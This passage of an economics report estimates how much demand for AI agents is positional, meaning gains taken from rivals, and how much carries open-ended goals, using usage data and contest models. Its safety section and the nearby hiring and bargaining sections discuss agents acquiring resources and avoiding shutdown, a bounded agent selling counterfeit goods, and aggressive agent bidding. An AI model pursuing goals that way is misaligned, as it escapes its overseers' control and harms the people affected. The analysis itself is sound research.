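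Nobody publishes what companies spend on agents by function. Token counts are the nearest substitute, since many customers pay by the token. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, programming took 58 percent of tokens in 2025, according to a study that Stein cites. Its share of spending was probably a little higher, because programming is one of the better-paid jobs, and Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that API customers choose its most expensive class of model more often for tasks from such jobs.

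Software's share is even higher by two other measures. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, nearly 75 percent of the messages that business customers send to agents are for coding or running computer systems and agents. Among the 177,436 publicly available tools Stein collected that connect agents to other software, 90 percent of downloads were for software development and other IT work. Downloads exaggerate this share because developers install many tools they barely use. On a registry that counts uses, it was 80 percent.

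| What the source counts | Software's share |
|---|---|
| AI-using American firms that use it in IT (Bonney and colleagues) | 41% |
| Deployed agents that work in technology (*Measuring Agents in Production*) | 48% |
| Actions by customers' agents (Anthropic) | 49.7% |
| Tokens bought on OpenRouter (Stein) | 58% |
| Messages to agents from business customers (OpenAI) | Nearly 75% |
| Downloads of agent tools (Stein) | 90% |

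Anthropic's data on tool calls provides the best available weights for business functions, because it covers only agents and divides their work by function. The data comes from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and it overstates programming's share, because an agent may edit the same file twenty times to finish one job.

### What the buyer gains and who loses it

Back-office agents do work such as matching invoices to deliveries, which saves the buyer a clerk's time without taking anything from a rival. The clerk may lose pay, but the clerk's hours become available for other work, so the saving is new value. Job losses are uncommon so far. Bonney and colleagues found that only 2 percent of firms had reduced employment. A few back-office tasks only transfer money, such as pressing suppliers to accept later payment. A positional share of 0 to 10 percent seems reasonable.

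Customer service agents also mostly save time, for the company and often for the customer. But a company can set an agent to talk people out of cancelling a subscription or claiming a refund. Whatever the company gains that way comes from the customer, or from the competitor the customer was about to join. The range for the positional share is 0 to 20 percent.

Marketing agents write advertisements, choose audiences and adjust bids. Cheaper copy for the same campaign is a saving, but most buyers also want more customers, and the study of statin advertising suggests that 35 to 75 percent of that gain comes from rivals. Nobody has done a similar study of sales agents, so this report applies the same range to them. The industry blog SaaStr describes how its own sales agent found a customer, kept up the conversation and won a $100,000 deal without human help. Whether that deal created new value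 or took business from a rival depends on what the customer would otherwise have bought.

SaaStr also reports that 83 percent of sales teams that use AI had revenue growth, compared with 66 percent of those that don't. Figures like these, which often come from consultancies and software vendors, call for caution because growing teams can better afford new tools, and a team can grow by taking its competitors' customers.

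Finance and accounting agents mostly do ordinary clerical work, such as preparing budgets, reconciling accounts and writing reports, but some trade. One group of tool calls in Anthropic's sample consisted of agents buying and selling cryptocurrency for profit, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the trades were real. The low positional share of 10 percent assumes that trading is rare, and the high share of 33 percent matches the upper estimate for the finance industry as a whole. Some work done by finance teams is advertising. OpenAI's finance team, for example, uses agents to work out where the next marketing dollar would earn the most.

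In a lawsuit, nearly everything one side gains comes from the other. A well-drafted contract can leave both parties better off, because each knows what the other has promised. No source divides legal agents' work between disputes and contracts, so the range for the positional share is wide, at 25 to 75 percent. Legal work is only 0.9 percent of tool calls, so this uncertainty hardly affects the total.

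Security agents try to find weaknesses before thieves do. Fixing one shop's payment page may send thieves to another shop, as extra police in one town can send them to the next. But a fix to software that thousands of shops use protects all of them. The estimated positional share is 5 to 50 percent, and the high end assumes that half of the thieves move to other targets. The estimate excludes agents that carry out attacks, whose gains come entirely from other people's losses.

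Research agents have an estimated positional share of 10 to 35 percent. The upper end is close to the one-third share in the example of two laboratories racing to a discovery.

### What the software is for

Suppose two AI agents each speed up a database. One works for a hospital, which can then fit in more scans each day. The other works for a company that bids for advertising space and can then outbid slower competitors. The agents might run the same commands and edit the same kinds of files, and Anthropic's classification would put both under software engineering. But the hospital's gain is new value, while the bidding company's gain comes largely from its competitors.

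Software's positional share therefore depends on the activity it serves, and nobody has published a breakdown of agents' programming by end use. Some of that programming seems to belong to other business functions. OpenAI reports that more than a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. In *Enterprise signals*, 26 percent of sales staff's messages are about running systems and agents. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) lists automated trading among the kinds of work that grow most at weekends in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A salesperson's script for finding customers and an amateur's trading program both look like software in the data.

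The low estimate assumes that 15 percent of agents' code serves advertising, sales and trading, that 35 percent of the gain from this code comes at others' expense, and that none of the gain from other code does. Software's positional share is then about 5 percent. The high estimate assumes that 20 percent of the code serves those three activities and that 75 percent of the gain from it comes at others' expense, which contributes 15 percentage points. It also assumes that a fifth of the gain from all other code comes at rivals' expense, because a better product attracts their customers. That adds 16 points, for a total of about 30 percent.

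The estimate for software stops at 30 percent because companies write a great deal of code for their own use, such as payroll and stock control, which mainly saves them time. Someone could argue for a higher figure, since most software for sale competes with something similar. A new note-taking app, for example, gets most of its users from other note-taking apps. Data analysis is similarly hard to place because its value depends on the decision it informs, so it gets the same range of 5 to 30 percent.

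### The positional share of agent demand

The table applies these ranges to Anthropic's tool calls. The shares of agent activity are measurements, which Cosmic and, for legal work, SaaStr copied from Anthropic's chart. The positional shares are judgments. The last 24.1 percent of activity includes customer service, security and research, but neither copy gives their separate shares, so the table uses the simple average of their three ranges, 5 to 35 percent, for the whole remainder.

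| Function | Share of agent activity | Positional share, low | Positional share, high | Adds to total, low | Adds to total, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 49.7% | 5% | 30% | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| Back office | 9.1% | 0% | 10% | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Marketing and copywriting | 4.4% | 35% | 75% | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Sales and customer records | 4.3% | 35% | 75% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Finance and accounting | 4.0% | 10% | 33% | 0.4 | 1.3 |
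| Data analysis | 3.5% | 5% | 30% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 25% | 75% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Everything else | 24.1% | 5% | 35% | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Total | 100% | | | 7.5 | 33.8 |

On these assumptions, between 8 and 34 percent of the demand for agents is positional. Marketing, sales and legal work make up less than a tenth of agents' activity, but they account for 43 percent of the positional demand in the low estimate and 21 percent in the high one.

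The estimate depends most on the positional share of software. Raising that share from 5 to 30 percent, with everything else at its low value, adds 12.4 points, almost half of the gap between the low and high totals. Raising only the unclassified remainder to its high value adds 7.2 points. Marketing and sales together add 3.5 points, and the other four functions together add 3.2. A survey of what agents' code is for would therefore narrow the estimate more than another study of advertising.

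The estimated positional share of agents' work depends only slightly on how much of that work is software. If software's weight were anywhere from 30 to 90 percent and the other functions kept their proportions, the low estimate would stay between 5.5 and 8.5 percent and the high estimate between 31 and 35 percent. The range is narrow because the other functions average 10 to 38 percent positional, which is not far from software's 5 to 30 percent.

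The calculation also assumes that every tool call is worth the same to its buyer. A programming agent takes many small steps, while a sales agent may win a large order with a few messages. If each call in marketing, sales and legal work were worth five times as much as a call in other functions, the total would be 15 to 45 percent.

Counting firms instead of activity would raise the positional share further. Suppose we count only the three functions that Bonney and colleagues found most common, and treat strategy and business development as being as positional as sales. Sales, marketing and strategy then get 70 percent of the weight and IT gets 30 percent, which makes the positional share 26 to 62 percent. This is a poor measure of demand for agents, because it covers all AI, ignores how much each firm uses, and leaves out less common functions such as production and sourcing, where little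 is positional. But it shows that a survey of firms can make AI look far more competitive than the work agents do.

Agents are also spreading fastest in the more positional functions. OpenAI reports that between February and the summer of 2026, weekly Codex users at its business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales, 41-fold in recruiting and 26-fold in marketing, but only fivefold in engineering. Recruiting is partly positional too, since a hospital that reaches a nurse first may leave another hospital short. In Anthropic's API data, the share of work that went to finding and contacting sales prospects and the share that went to trading and watching markets each at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026.

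These growth rates start from very small numbers, and they measure growth in users rather than in work done. If marketing, sales and legal work doubled their share of agents' activity, with the whole increase coming out of software's share, the total would rise from 8–34 percent to 10–38 percent.

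## What happens to contests when effort becomes cheaper

The estimate that 8 to 34 percent of the demand for agents is positional applies at today's prices. If agents make legal research or programming much cheaper, companies will buy more of it. The positional share will stay the same only if they buy more of everything in the same proportion.

When effort becomes cheaper, spending on ordinary tasks can fall while spending on contests stays the same. In the dispute over the leaking roof, the customer and the builder each spend $25,000, which buys 100 hours of legal work at $250 an hour. If AI halves the price, each still spends $25,000 in the lottery model but buys 200 hours. Their chances remain even, and the court has twice as much to read. But if the builder's yearly accounts take 100 hours at either price, their cost falls from $25,000 to $12,500. The lawsuit's share of the builder's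 spending on the two jobs then rises from half to two-thirds.

If all positional work by agents doubled in this way and their other work stayed the same, the positional share would rise from 8–34 percent to 15–51 percent. This is a high estimate, because cheaper code also leads companies to commission useful programs that they couldn't afford before. If the other work doubles too, the share doesn't change, and if it more than doubles, the share falls.

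### What else changes besides the price

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives a formula from which we can work out what *n* equal contestants spend in total on a prize worth *V*:

total spending = R(n − 1)V/n

*R* measures how sharply extra effort changes the odds, and it is 1 in the lottery. Total spending doesn't depend on the price of effort, so agents change total spending only if they also change something else, such as the number of contestants, or if they reach some contestants before others.

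Suppose only the builder has an agent that halves the cost of legal work. The builder's chance of winning rises to two-thirds, and each side spends about $22,200. The builder's expected gain rises from $25,000 to $44,400, so an agent that the customer can't get is worth up to $19,400 to the builder. The customer's expected gain falls from $25,000 to $11,100, so the customer would pay up to $13,900 for the same agent. Once both have one, each side's expected gain returns to $25,000, less whatever it paid for its agent. Contests can therefore create strong demand for agents that leave the contestants no better off as a group.

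*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* describes how a lucky win at the start of a long contest can also reduce what contestants spend relative to the prize, by turning an even race into a lopsided one.

The formula also assumes that every unit of effort costs the same, which is seldom true of people. A lawyer's twelfth hour in a day is worse than the first, and the next lawyer a firm hires may be less able than the last. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, quote the result that when effort *x* costs x^γ, *n* equal contestants use up (1/γ)(n − 1)/n of the prize. Two rivals therefore use up a quarter of the prize if γ is 2, meaning that twice the effort costs four times as much, and half if γ is 1. A company can usually run a second copy of an agent for the same price as the first, so agents probably push γ towards 1. Spending on some contests could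 then rise to as much as twice its current level, even though each unit of effort is cheaper.

When competing becomes easier, new contestants also enter, as seems to have happened with people who sue without a lawyer. With more contestants, their combined effort uses up more of the prize's value.

### More to create and more to take

So far the prize has been a fixed sum. Glode and Ordoñez (2024), in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, study firms that compete for each other's output, so that better technology also makes the prize bigger. Each of two firms divides its resources between creating value and taking value from the other. If firm *i* puts *s* into creating and *x* into taking, and its rival is firm *j*, firm *i* earns

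π(sᵢ) × [1 − α(xⱼ)] + π(sⱼ) × α(xᵢ)

Here π is what a firm creates and α is the fraction of the other's output that it manages to take. The first term is what firm *i* keeps of its own output, and the second is what it takes from its rival. The firm divides its resources so that the last unit earns the same in either use:

π′(sᵢ) × [1 − α(xⱼ)] = π(sⱼ) × α′(xᵢ)

The left side is the return on one more unit of creating, after the rival takes its share, and the right side is the return on one more unit of taking.

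If a new technology makes every firm twice as good at creating, firms divide their resources between creating and taking exactly as before. Creating pays twice as much, but so does taking, because rivals have twice as much to take. If the technology instead makes every firm better at taking, taking pays more and creating pays less, so firms move resources from creating to taking. A technology that improves both also moves resources towards taking, even if it improves creating far more.

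For a worked example, give each firm one unit of resources, let output be *A* times the part spent on creating, and let the fraction taken be φ√x. The condition becomes

1 − φ√x = φ(1 − x)/(2√x)

and its solution is √x = (1 − √(1 − φ²))/φ. Productivity, *A*, has dropped out.

| φ | Resources spent on taking | Fraction of rival's output taken | Output of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 13% | 0.93 × A |
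| 0.8 | 25% | 40% | 0.75 × A |
| 0.95 | 52% | 69% | 0.48 × A |

At φ = 0.8, each firm takes 40 percent of its rival's output and loses 40 percent of its own. The transfers cancel out, and both firms produce a quarter less than if neither took anything. If a technology doubles *A* and also raises φ from 0.5 to 0.8, output grows by 62 percent instead of doubling.

The share of resources that firms spend on taking can be much larger than the share of output lost. In Glode and Ordoñez's numerical example, creating and taking both have strongly diminishing returns, and the two technologies improve together on a scale from 0 to 1. Solving their equations at 0.5 shows firms spending 48 percent of their resources on taking, while output is only 3 percent lower than it would be without any taking. At 1, they spend 83 percent on taking and output is 16 percent lower. Near the top of the scale, output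 falls slightly even as the technologies improve. Taking also makes resources such as skilled workers more expensive, since firms want them for both purposes. At 0.5, firms pay nearly twice as much for a unit of resources as they would if nobody could take anything.

The result doesn't always hold. If only one firm becomes better at creating, that firm does put more into creating. Better technology moves resources towards taking only if it raises the return on an extra unit of taking by a larger percentage than the return on an extra unit of creating. That condition can fail when the amount a firm can take doesn't depend on how much its rival produces. Suppose a firm has one unit of resources, produces *A* per unit spent on creating, and takes *g*√*x* from its rival by spending *x* on taking. Its best choice is to spend (*g*/2*A*)² of its resources on taking. With *g* and *A* both at 1, that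 is 25 percent. If technology doubles *A* and raises *g* by half, it falls to 14 percent, even though taking has become easier.

So it matters whether the prize grows with the economy. Repairing the damage from a leaking roof costs the same however productive the builder becomes, so better building methods would draw the builder's resources away from lawsuits. In Glode and Ordoñez's version for lawsuits, the winner collects the damages or everything the defendant has, whichever is smaller, and their result holds only when the damages are large. The result fits lobbying better, because a richer country collects more tax for lobbyists to pursue. It probably fits advertising too, since a richer town buys more shoes.

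The paper doesn't measure how much any technology has made it easier to take value from others. Its main application is the trading speed race, where faster networks help firms both serve their clients and trade ahead of each other. A 2022 draft by Glode and Ordoñez also mentions AI, which speeds up the invention of drugs and materials and makes it easier to copy a rival's inventions.

### Farmers, criminals and police

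In *Capitalism in the age of robots*, Turner (2018) imagines a country where 100 farmers grow all the food. They become twice as productive, so 50 farmers are enough. In the usual account of economic growth, the other 50 go to work in factories, and everyone gets washing machines as well as food. In Turner's alternative, 25 become criminals and 25 become police to protect the farmers, so people have the same amount of food as before and no new goods.

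National accounts would still record some growth, because they generally leave out crime and value policing at its cost. If a police officer earns what a farmer used to earn, measured output would rise by 25 percent.

Turner also argues that automation removes fewer jobs from zero-sum work than from other work. When robots clean hotel rooms faster, hotels need fewer cleaners, because people want only so many more clean rooms. When AI finds legal precedents faster, lawyers may research each case more thoroughly, since each side needs to do better than the other. Turner suggests there may be no limit to the processing power lawyers will use. The lottery model supports this for the amount of effort, but total spending stays below the value of the prize however cheap processing becomes.

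The farmer example doesn't show where displaced workers go. Turner accepts that displaced workers could make other goods or everyone could work less, but he expects contests to grow because people care about rank and disagree about politics. The evidence on household spending doesn't establish that people compete harder for rank as they get richer, so the direction of the shift is less certain than he suggests.

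### Job applications and screening

Hiring is a contest in which both sides now use AI to save effort. *Robots screening robots* (Stoller, 2026) reports that more than half of job candidates use AI to apply, and nearly 90 percent of companies use it to screen them. eMarketer's *The AI hiring arms race is pitting bots against recruiters*, citing The New York Times, reports that applications on LinkedIn rose 45 percent in a year. These figures don't show that hiring now uses more resources in total, because screening software also saves recruiters time.

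*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) treats the flood of applications as a case of congestion. Suppose ten employers each have one vacancy and 100 people are looking for work. If each person sends two applications, each employer reads 20 on average. If AI agents apply to all ten jobs for everyone, each employer reads 100. The employers still hire ten people, and each applicant still has one chance in ten on average. If checking an application costs $5, the total cost of screening rises from $1,000 to $5,000. An applicant who sends only two applications while everyone else sends ten has about one chance in fifty, so each person has a reason to apply to all ten jobs.

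One remedy is to charge people for the burden they put on others. If each application cost $5 to send, people would apply only where they had a reasonable chance. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to add charges or limits of this kind. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for visiting their pages.

AI can also end a contest by making effort useless as a signal of ability. A tailored cover letter is useful to an employer only if good candidates find it easier to write than weak ones do. Frankel and Kartik show that making such signals easier to produce doesn't by itself reduce the waste, because everyone sends more. In their main case, the share of the benefit wasted on signaling is β/(β + σ), where β is how steeply the reward rises with perceived ability and σ is how quickly the advantage of abler people in producing the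 signal grows. If β is 1 and AI cuts σ from 1 to 0.5, the waste rises from 50 to 67 percent. If AI removes the advantage entirely, everyone's letter looks the same, and employers have no reason to read them.

Something similar happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the site's coding jobs, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Before tools like ChatGPT spread, making an application one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less. Afterwards this advantage shrank sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

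Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market without written applications. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent, but the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent, partly because workers no longer spent time writing applications.

AI seems to have disrupted the real market less than the simulated one. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that employers on Freelancer gave more weight to workers' past jobs on the platform, and it found no evidence that wages or the number of hires changed. It also warns that AI could have larger effects where nothing limits how many applications people send. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) makes a similar theoretical argument. As applicants with similar records differ more in their skill at polishing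 applications, the best hiring rule comes closer to relying only on qualifications and work history. Applicants may then compete to build that history, which is harder for someone looking for a first job.

### When cheap agents shrink a contest

Agents can also reduce contests by making it easier to find information and reach agreements. A shopper's agent can read every review and compare every price, so advertisements and sales tricks should affect it less than they affect a tired person. This lowers *R* in the formula for total spending. If the shoe shops' customers relied on such agents and *R* fell from 1 to 0.2, each shop would spend $4,000 on advertising instead of $20,000. If shoppers also noticed lower prices more quickly, the $80,000 of profit would shrink, and the shops would have less reason to compete for it.

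Agents could help settle disputes too. Taking the lawsuit over the roof to trial would still cost the two sides $50,000, so settling early would save them as much as before, and negotiating would cost them less. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to hurry and can bargain over a summer rental with many landlords at once, starting a year and a half ahead.

Abramowicz (2026) argues that if AI makes legal services cheaper, courts should adapt their procedures, for example by letting more cases go to a verdict. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) are less sure that AI will lower the cost. They name the adversarial nature of legal work as one of three obstacles, along with regulation and the need for people to check what AI writes.

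The two views are compatible if the rules limit how much each side can do. Suppose a court allows each side one 20-page brief. If AI cuts the cost of writing each brief from $10,000 to $1,000, the two sides together save $18,000. Without the limit, they may spend the savings on more briefs. Similar limits may also have kept New Jersey's pay hearings cheap.

Persuasion may be harder to weaken, because sellers adapt. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making it easy to compare shops, but the differences persisted. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to hide their prices in more sophisticated ways, and companies already write web pages to influence AI models instead of people. An agent supplied by a shopping site may also steer buyers towards the products that earn the site most, and sellers would then compete for the site's favour instead of the shopper's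 attention.

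## How much agent demand carries open-ended goals

An agent's job can be positional without being open-ended, or open-ended without being positional, so there are four combinations.

| | Bounded goal | Open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Write this reply brief by Friday | Keep raising our market share |
| Not positional | Reconcile these accounts | Keep lowering the cost of this drug |

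A reply brief answers the other side's arguments in a lawsuit. Almost all of its value comes at the opponent's expense, but the job ends when the lawyer files it. Reconciling accounts ends when a company's records match its bank's. Other goals have no such end point. A sales director with 20 percent of the market would like 21, and patients gain from every further cut in the price of a drug.

A buyer can often write the same job as a bounded or an open-ended goal. "Raise our market share to 20 percent by June" is bounded, while "keep looking for errors in our accounts" is open-ended because another search might always find one. A job can go on for years without being open-ended. An agent that answers customers' emails has new work every day, but more effort is worth nothing once the inbox is empty.

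### Why contests favour open-ended instructions

In a contest, how much is enough depends on what rivals do, so a target fixed in advance becomes outdated. Suppose two hotels bid for the top place on a search page. The higher bidder gets the place and pays its own bid for each click, and a click is worth $5 to either hotel. One manager tells an agent to bid $2.10, which beats the rival's $2.00 until the rival bids $2.20. The manager could send a new figure every hour, but it is easier to tell the agent to keep the top place. If the other manager does the same, and each agent adds 10 cents whenever it falls behind, the price reaches $5 after 28 more bids, and neither hotel then profits from the clicks.

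The accounts don't have this problem, because a rival's bookkeeping doesn't affect whether they balance. Cheap agents also make the open-ended instruction more practical, because a manager who had to pay a person to watch the bids all day might have settled for a fixed figure.

Competition may also make instructions more aggressive. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. People often do better by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are, and an AI agent's preferences are, in theory, easier to choose than an employee's. Suppose a landlord would accept any rent above $1,000 and a tenant would pay up to $1,200. A tenant whose agent refuses to pay more than $1,050 does well against a flexible landlord. But if the landlord's agent also refuses anything below $1,150,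 there is no deal, and they lose the $200 a month they could have shared. Hadfield and Koh raise this as a possibility and don't claim that buyers already do it.

Many contests end when a court gives judgment, an employer fills a post or a public tender closes. Contests for customers, search rankings and trading profits have no such endpoint, so positional work in marketing, sales and trading is probably open-ended more often than positional work in law or recruiting.

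### What keeps open-ended work within limits

The size of a prize limits how much is worth spending to win it, but an agent stops at that limit only if its goal includes the cost. In the town with two shoe shops, the shops competed for $80,000 of profit, and each stopped at $20,000 of advertising. Suppose one owner tells an agent to win as many customers as possible while the rival stays at $20,000. At $60,000 of advertising, the shop has three-quarters of the customers, who bring in $60,000, so it breaks even. At $100,000, it loses about $33,000, but the agent has done better at its goal because the shop now has five-sixths of the customers.

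Owners normally use a budget to keep an agent with an open-ended goal from working indefinitely. The budget stops the work without satisfying the goal, so the goal remains open-ended. An agent given $500 to reconcile the accounts might finish after spending $40, while one given $500 to raise market share has a use for all of it. Deadlines work in a similar way. Another hour on a reply brief due Friday might still improve the client's chances, so the deadline is part of what bounds the job.

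Human approval works less well when an agent takes hundreds of steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at set points, based on how risky and reversible an action is. People also stop paying close attention when they must approve one request after another, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue".

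### How people instruct agents

Most agent runs are short. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn, from a user's request until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. In the 2025 survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68 percent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

The longest agent runs are getting longer. One Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from 25 minutes in late September 2025. Johnston and colleagues found a nearly tenfold rise, over the first half of 2026, in the share of individual Codex users who had asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once.

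However, a long running time is weak evidence that an agent's goal is open-ended. Moving a large program to a new programming language can take an agent days, but the job has a definite end.

The companies that sell agents encourage customers to define when a task is finished. In April and May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each added a command that keeps a coding agent working towards a stated goal. OpenAI's version stops when the agent judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget (Willison 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends naming "one objective and one stopping condition" and choosing a task "smaller than an open-ended backlog".

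In Anthropic's version, a separate model checks after each turn whether the user's condition holds, and users can add a limit such as 20 turns. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example of raising a web page's score on a quality test to at least 90, with a limit of five tries. It also describes routines that run until someone turns them off, such as dealing with new bug reports every hour. These routines are still not open-ended, because each task in them ends.

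Developers follow this advice unevenly. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, classified 50 entries in a public library of loops, which are instructions that keep an agent working without step-by-step prompting. A test or rule could verify the goal in 66 percent of them, 74 percent specified when to stop, such as on success or lack of progress, and 36 percent included human approval. People publish these loops for others to copy, so they are probably more carefully written than the ones in everyday use.

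*Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) examined 36,487 GitHub projects and confirmed that 217 (0.6 percent) ran agents automatically. In a closer inspection of 256 projects, an AI model labeled the files and found a goal or stopping condition in 55 and a spending or turn limit in 101.

The other 201 projects did not necessarily have open-ended goals. Most of the confirmed loops started in response to an event in the project, usually to review a proposed code change, and a review ends once the agent posts its comments. The search also missed loops that developers schedule on their own computers, where long-running experiments are more likely to run.

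Some published research gives agents open-ended instructions. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) had an agent search for better prediction models that are easy to interpret, and told it to "Run until manually stopped". If the agent stopped anyway, a program automatically told it to continue. The researchers ended the search after 50 to 200 rounds. *EnvOpt* (2026) told an agent to make another agent cheaper to run, to treat one improvement as the start of the work, and to finish only when it had run out of ideas or money. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AutoResearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes a program that trains a model, tests the change for about five minutes, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats this indefinitely.

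The same sort of work can have an end. In *AgentDisCo* (2026), an agent improves a system's search coverage until the score reaches 9, five rounds pass without progress, or it completes 20 rounds. Only reaching a score of 9 satisfies the goal, and the other two rules limit the agent's effort.

None of these jobs is mainly positional. They all have a score that a computer can produce easily and as often as needed, which makes "keep improving" a practical instruction. Advertising and sales also produce such scores, in clicks and orders, so similar instructions may be common there, though advertisers have little reason to publish theirs as researchers do.

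External limits on agents are common but incomplete. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73 percent of its customers' agent actions, and at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, in 80 percent. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary.

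*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 20 of 30 agent products documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Limits matter even when the goal is bounded, because an agent can get stuck repeating a step, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes.

### Why the distinction matters for safety

AI safety researchers worry about open-ended goals because they make it useful for an agent to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems pursuing almost any goal will tend to do both, since both help them succeed. An agent that reconciles accounts has no use for a second computer once the accounts match, but an agent raising market share can always use more money, data and time.

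Giving agents targets they can reach is an obvious remedy, but it isn't enough to make them stop. The idea resembles "satisficing," a word the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Nick Bostrom showed the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014) with the example of paper clips, and it can also arise with invoices. Suppose an agent has to produce 1,000 correct invoices, and when it finishes there is a 99 percent chance that all of them are correct. Another check raises the chance to 99.5 percent, and the next to 99.7. If the agent is built to make success as likely as possible, and checking has no downside for it, it will keep checking and could always use more computers to do so.

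The agent could instead accept the first plan with, say, a 95 percent chance of success, but that plan might be drastic. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes that the agent choose at random from, for example, the best tenth of the actions a person might ordinarily take. This makes any action at most ten times as likely as it would be from a person, so a harmful action that people almost never take stays rare. The drawback is that the agent gives up the best plans.

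Buyers in contests have the most reason to refuse deliberately moderate agents, because they lose more by giving up the best plans. A hospital with a moderate scheduling agent fills slightly fewer appointments, whereas a company with a moderate sales agent may lose customers to a rival whose agent has no such limit.

One objection is that current agents don't keep maximizing indefinitely. With a definite task, they usually stop. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), 98.5 percent of coding runs finished within 80 steps when there was no fault or only a recoverable one. Even with an open-ended task, agents may stop too soon. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), agents tended to settle on the first answer that looked defensible, and a separate program had to send them back to search further. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that had to invent its own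 goals and kept generating the same tasks, which the paper attributes to training on single, well-defined problems.

These results suggest that persistence now comes more from the program around a model than from the model. That makes Omohundro's prediction less pressing for today's agents, but this may not last. Buyers already add programs that keep agents going, and *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* proposes training models to get better at pursuing open-ended goals.

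Another objection is that a bounded goal can be dangerous too. Hadfield and Koh quote an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction sets a target, a deadline and a budget, but an agent could meet it by selling counterfeit goods. They compare instructions to contracts, which can never cover every case, and warn that nobody can be sure what goal a trained system is pursuing. Counting open-ended instructions therefore measures what buyers ask for, which may differ from what agents do.

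*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also applies satisficing to the way a model produces its answers. Without retraining the model, its method makes answers as good as possible on one criterion while keeping the others above an acceptable level. The paper leaves for later work the question of whether this prevents a model from pushing one measure too far.

### Estimating the fraction

Let *P* be the positional share of agents' work, *a* the chance that a positional job has an open-ended goal, and *b* the same chance for other work. Then

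fraction with open-ended goals = P × a + (1 − P) × b

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 0.3, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1. Positional work with open-ended goals then makes up 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of agents' work, and other work with open-ended goals makes up 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. In this example, 19 percent of agents' work has an open-ended goal, and nearly two-thirds of that is positional.

The result changes a good deal with the inputs. The table shows the effect of varying each input alone and then all three together. The range for *P* is the estimated positional share of agent demand, 8 to 34 percent, and the ranges for *a* and *b* are invented.

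| Input that changes | From | To | Fraction with open-ended goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P* | 0.08 | 0.34 | 12% to 20% |
| *a* | 0.2 | 0.6 | 13% to 25% |
| *b* | 0.02 | 0.3 | 13% to 33% |
| All three | Lowest values | Highest values | 3% to 40% |

The chance of an open-ended goal in ordinary work, *b*, has the largest effect on the total, because most of the work is ordinary. Raising *b* by 10 percentage points adds 7 points to the total, while raising *a*, the chance in contests, by 10 adds only 3. The positional share, *P*, matters only if *a* and *b* differ.

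None of the studies of agents described here estimates *a*, *b* or the total. Macedo's figures come closest. A third of the loops in that library had no goal that a test or rule could verify, but that share can't be used as *b* because such a loop can still end, for example when an editor approves a draft. An AI company could estimate all three inputs by checking, for a sample of its customers' instructions, whether a definite result would end the job and whether the gain comes from a rival.

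Such a study would have to weight jobs by how much work they involve, since open-ended jobs tend to run longer. If 5 percent of jobs were open-ended and each used ten times as much computing as an ordinary job, they would account for about 34 percent of all computing. The estimate of *P* is based on agents' actions, so *a* and *b* should also be shares of actions, not jobs.
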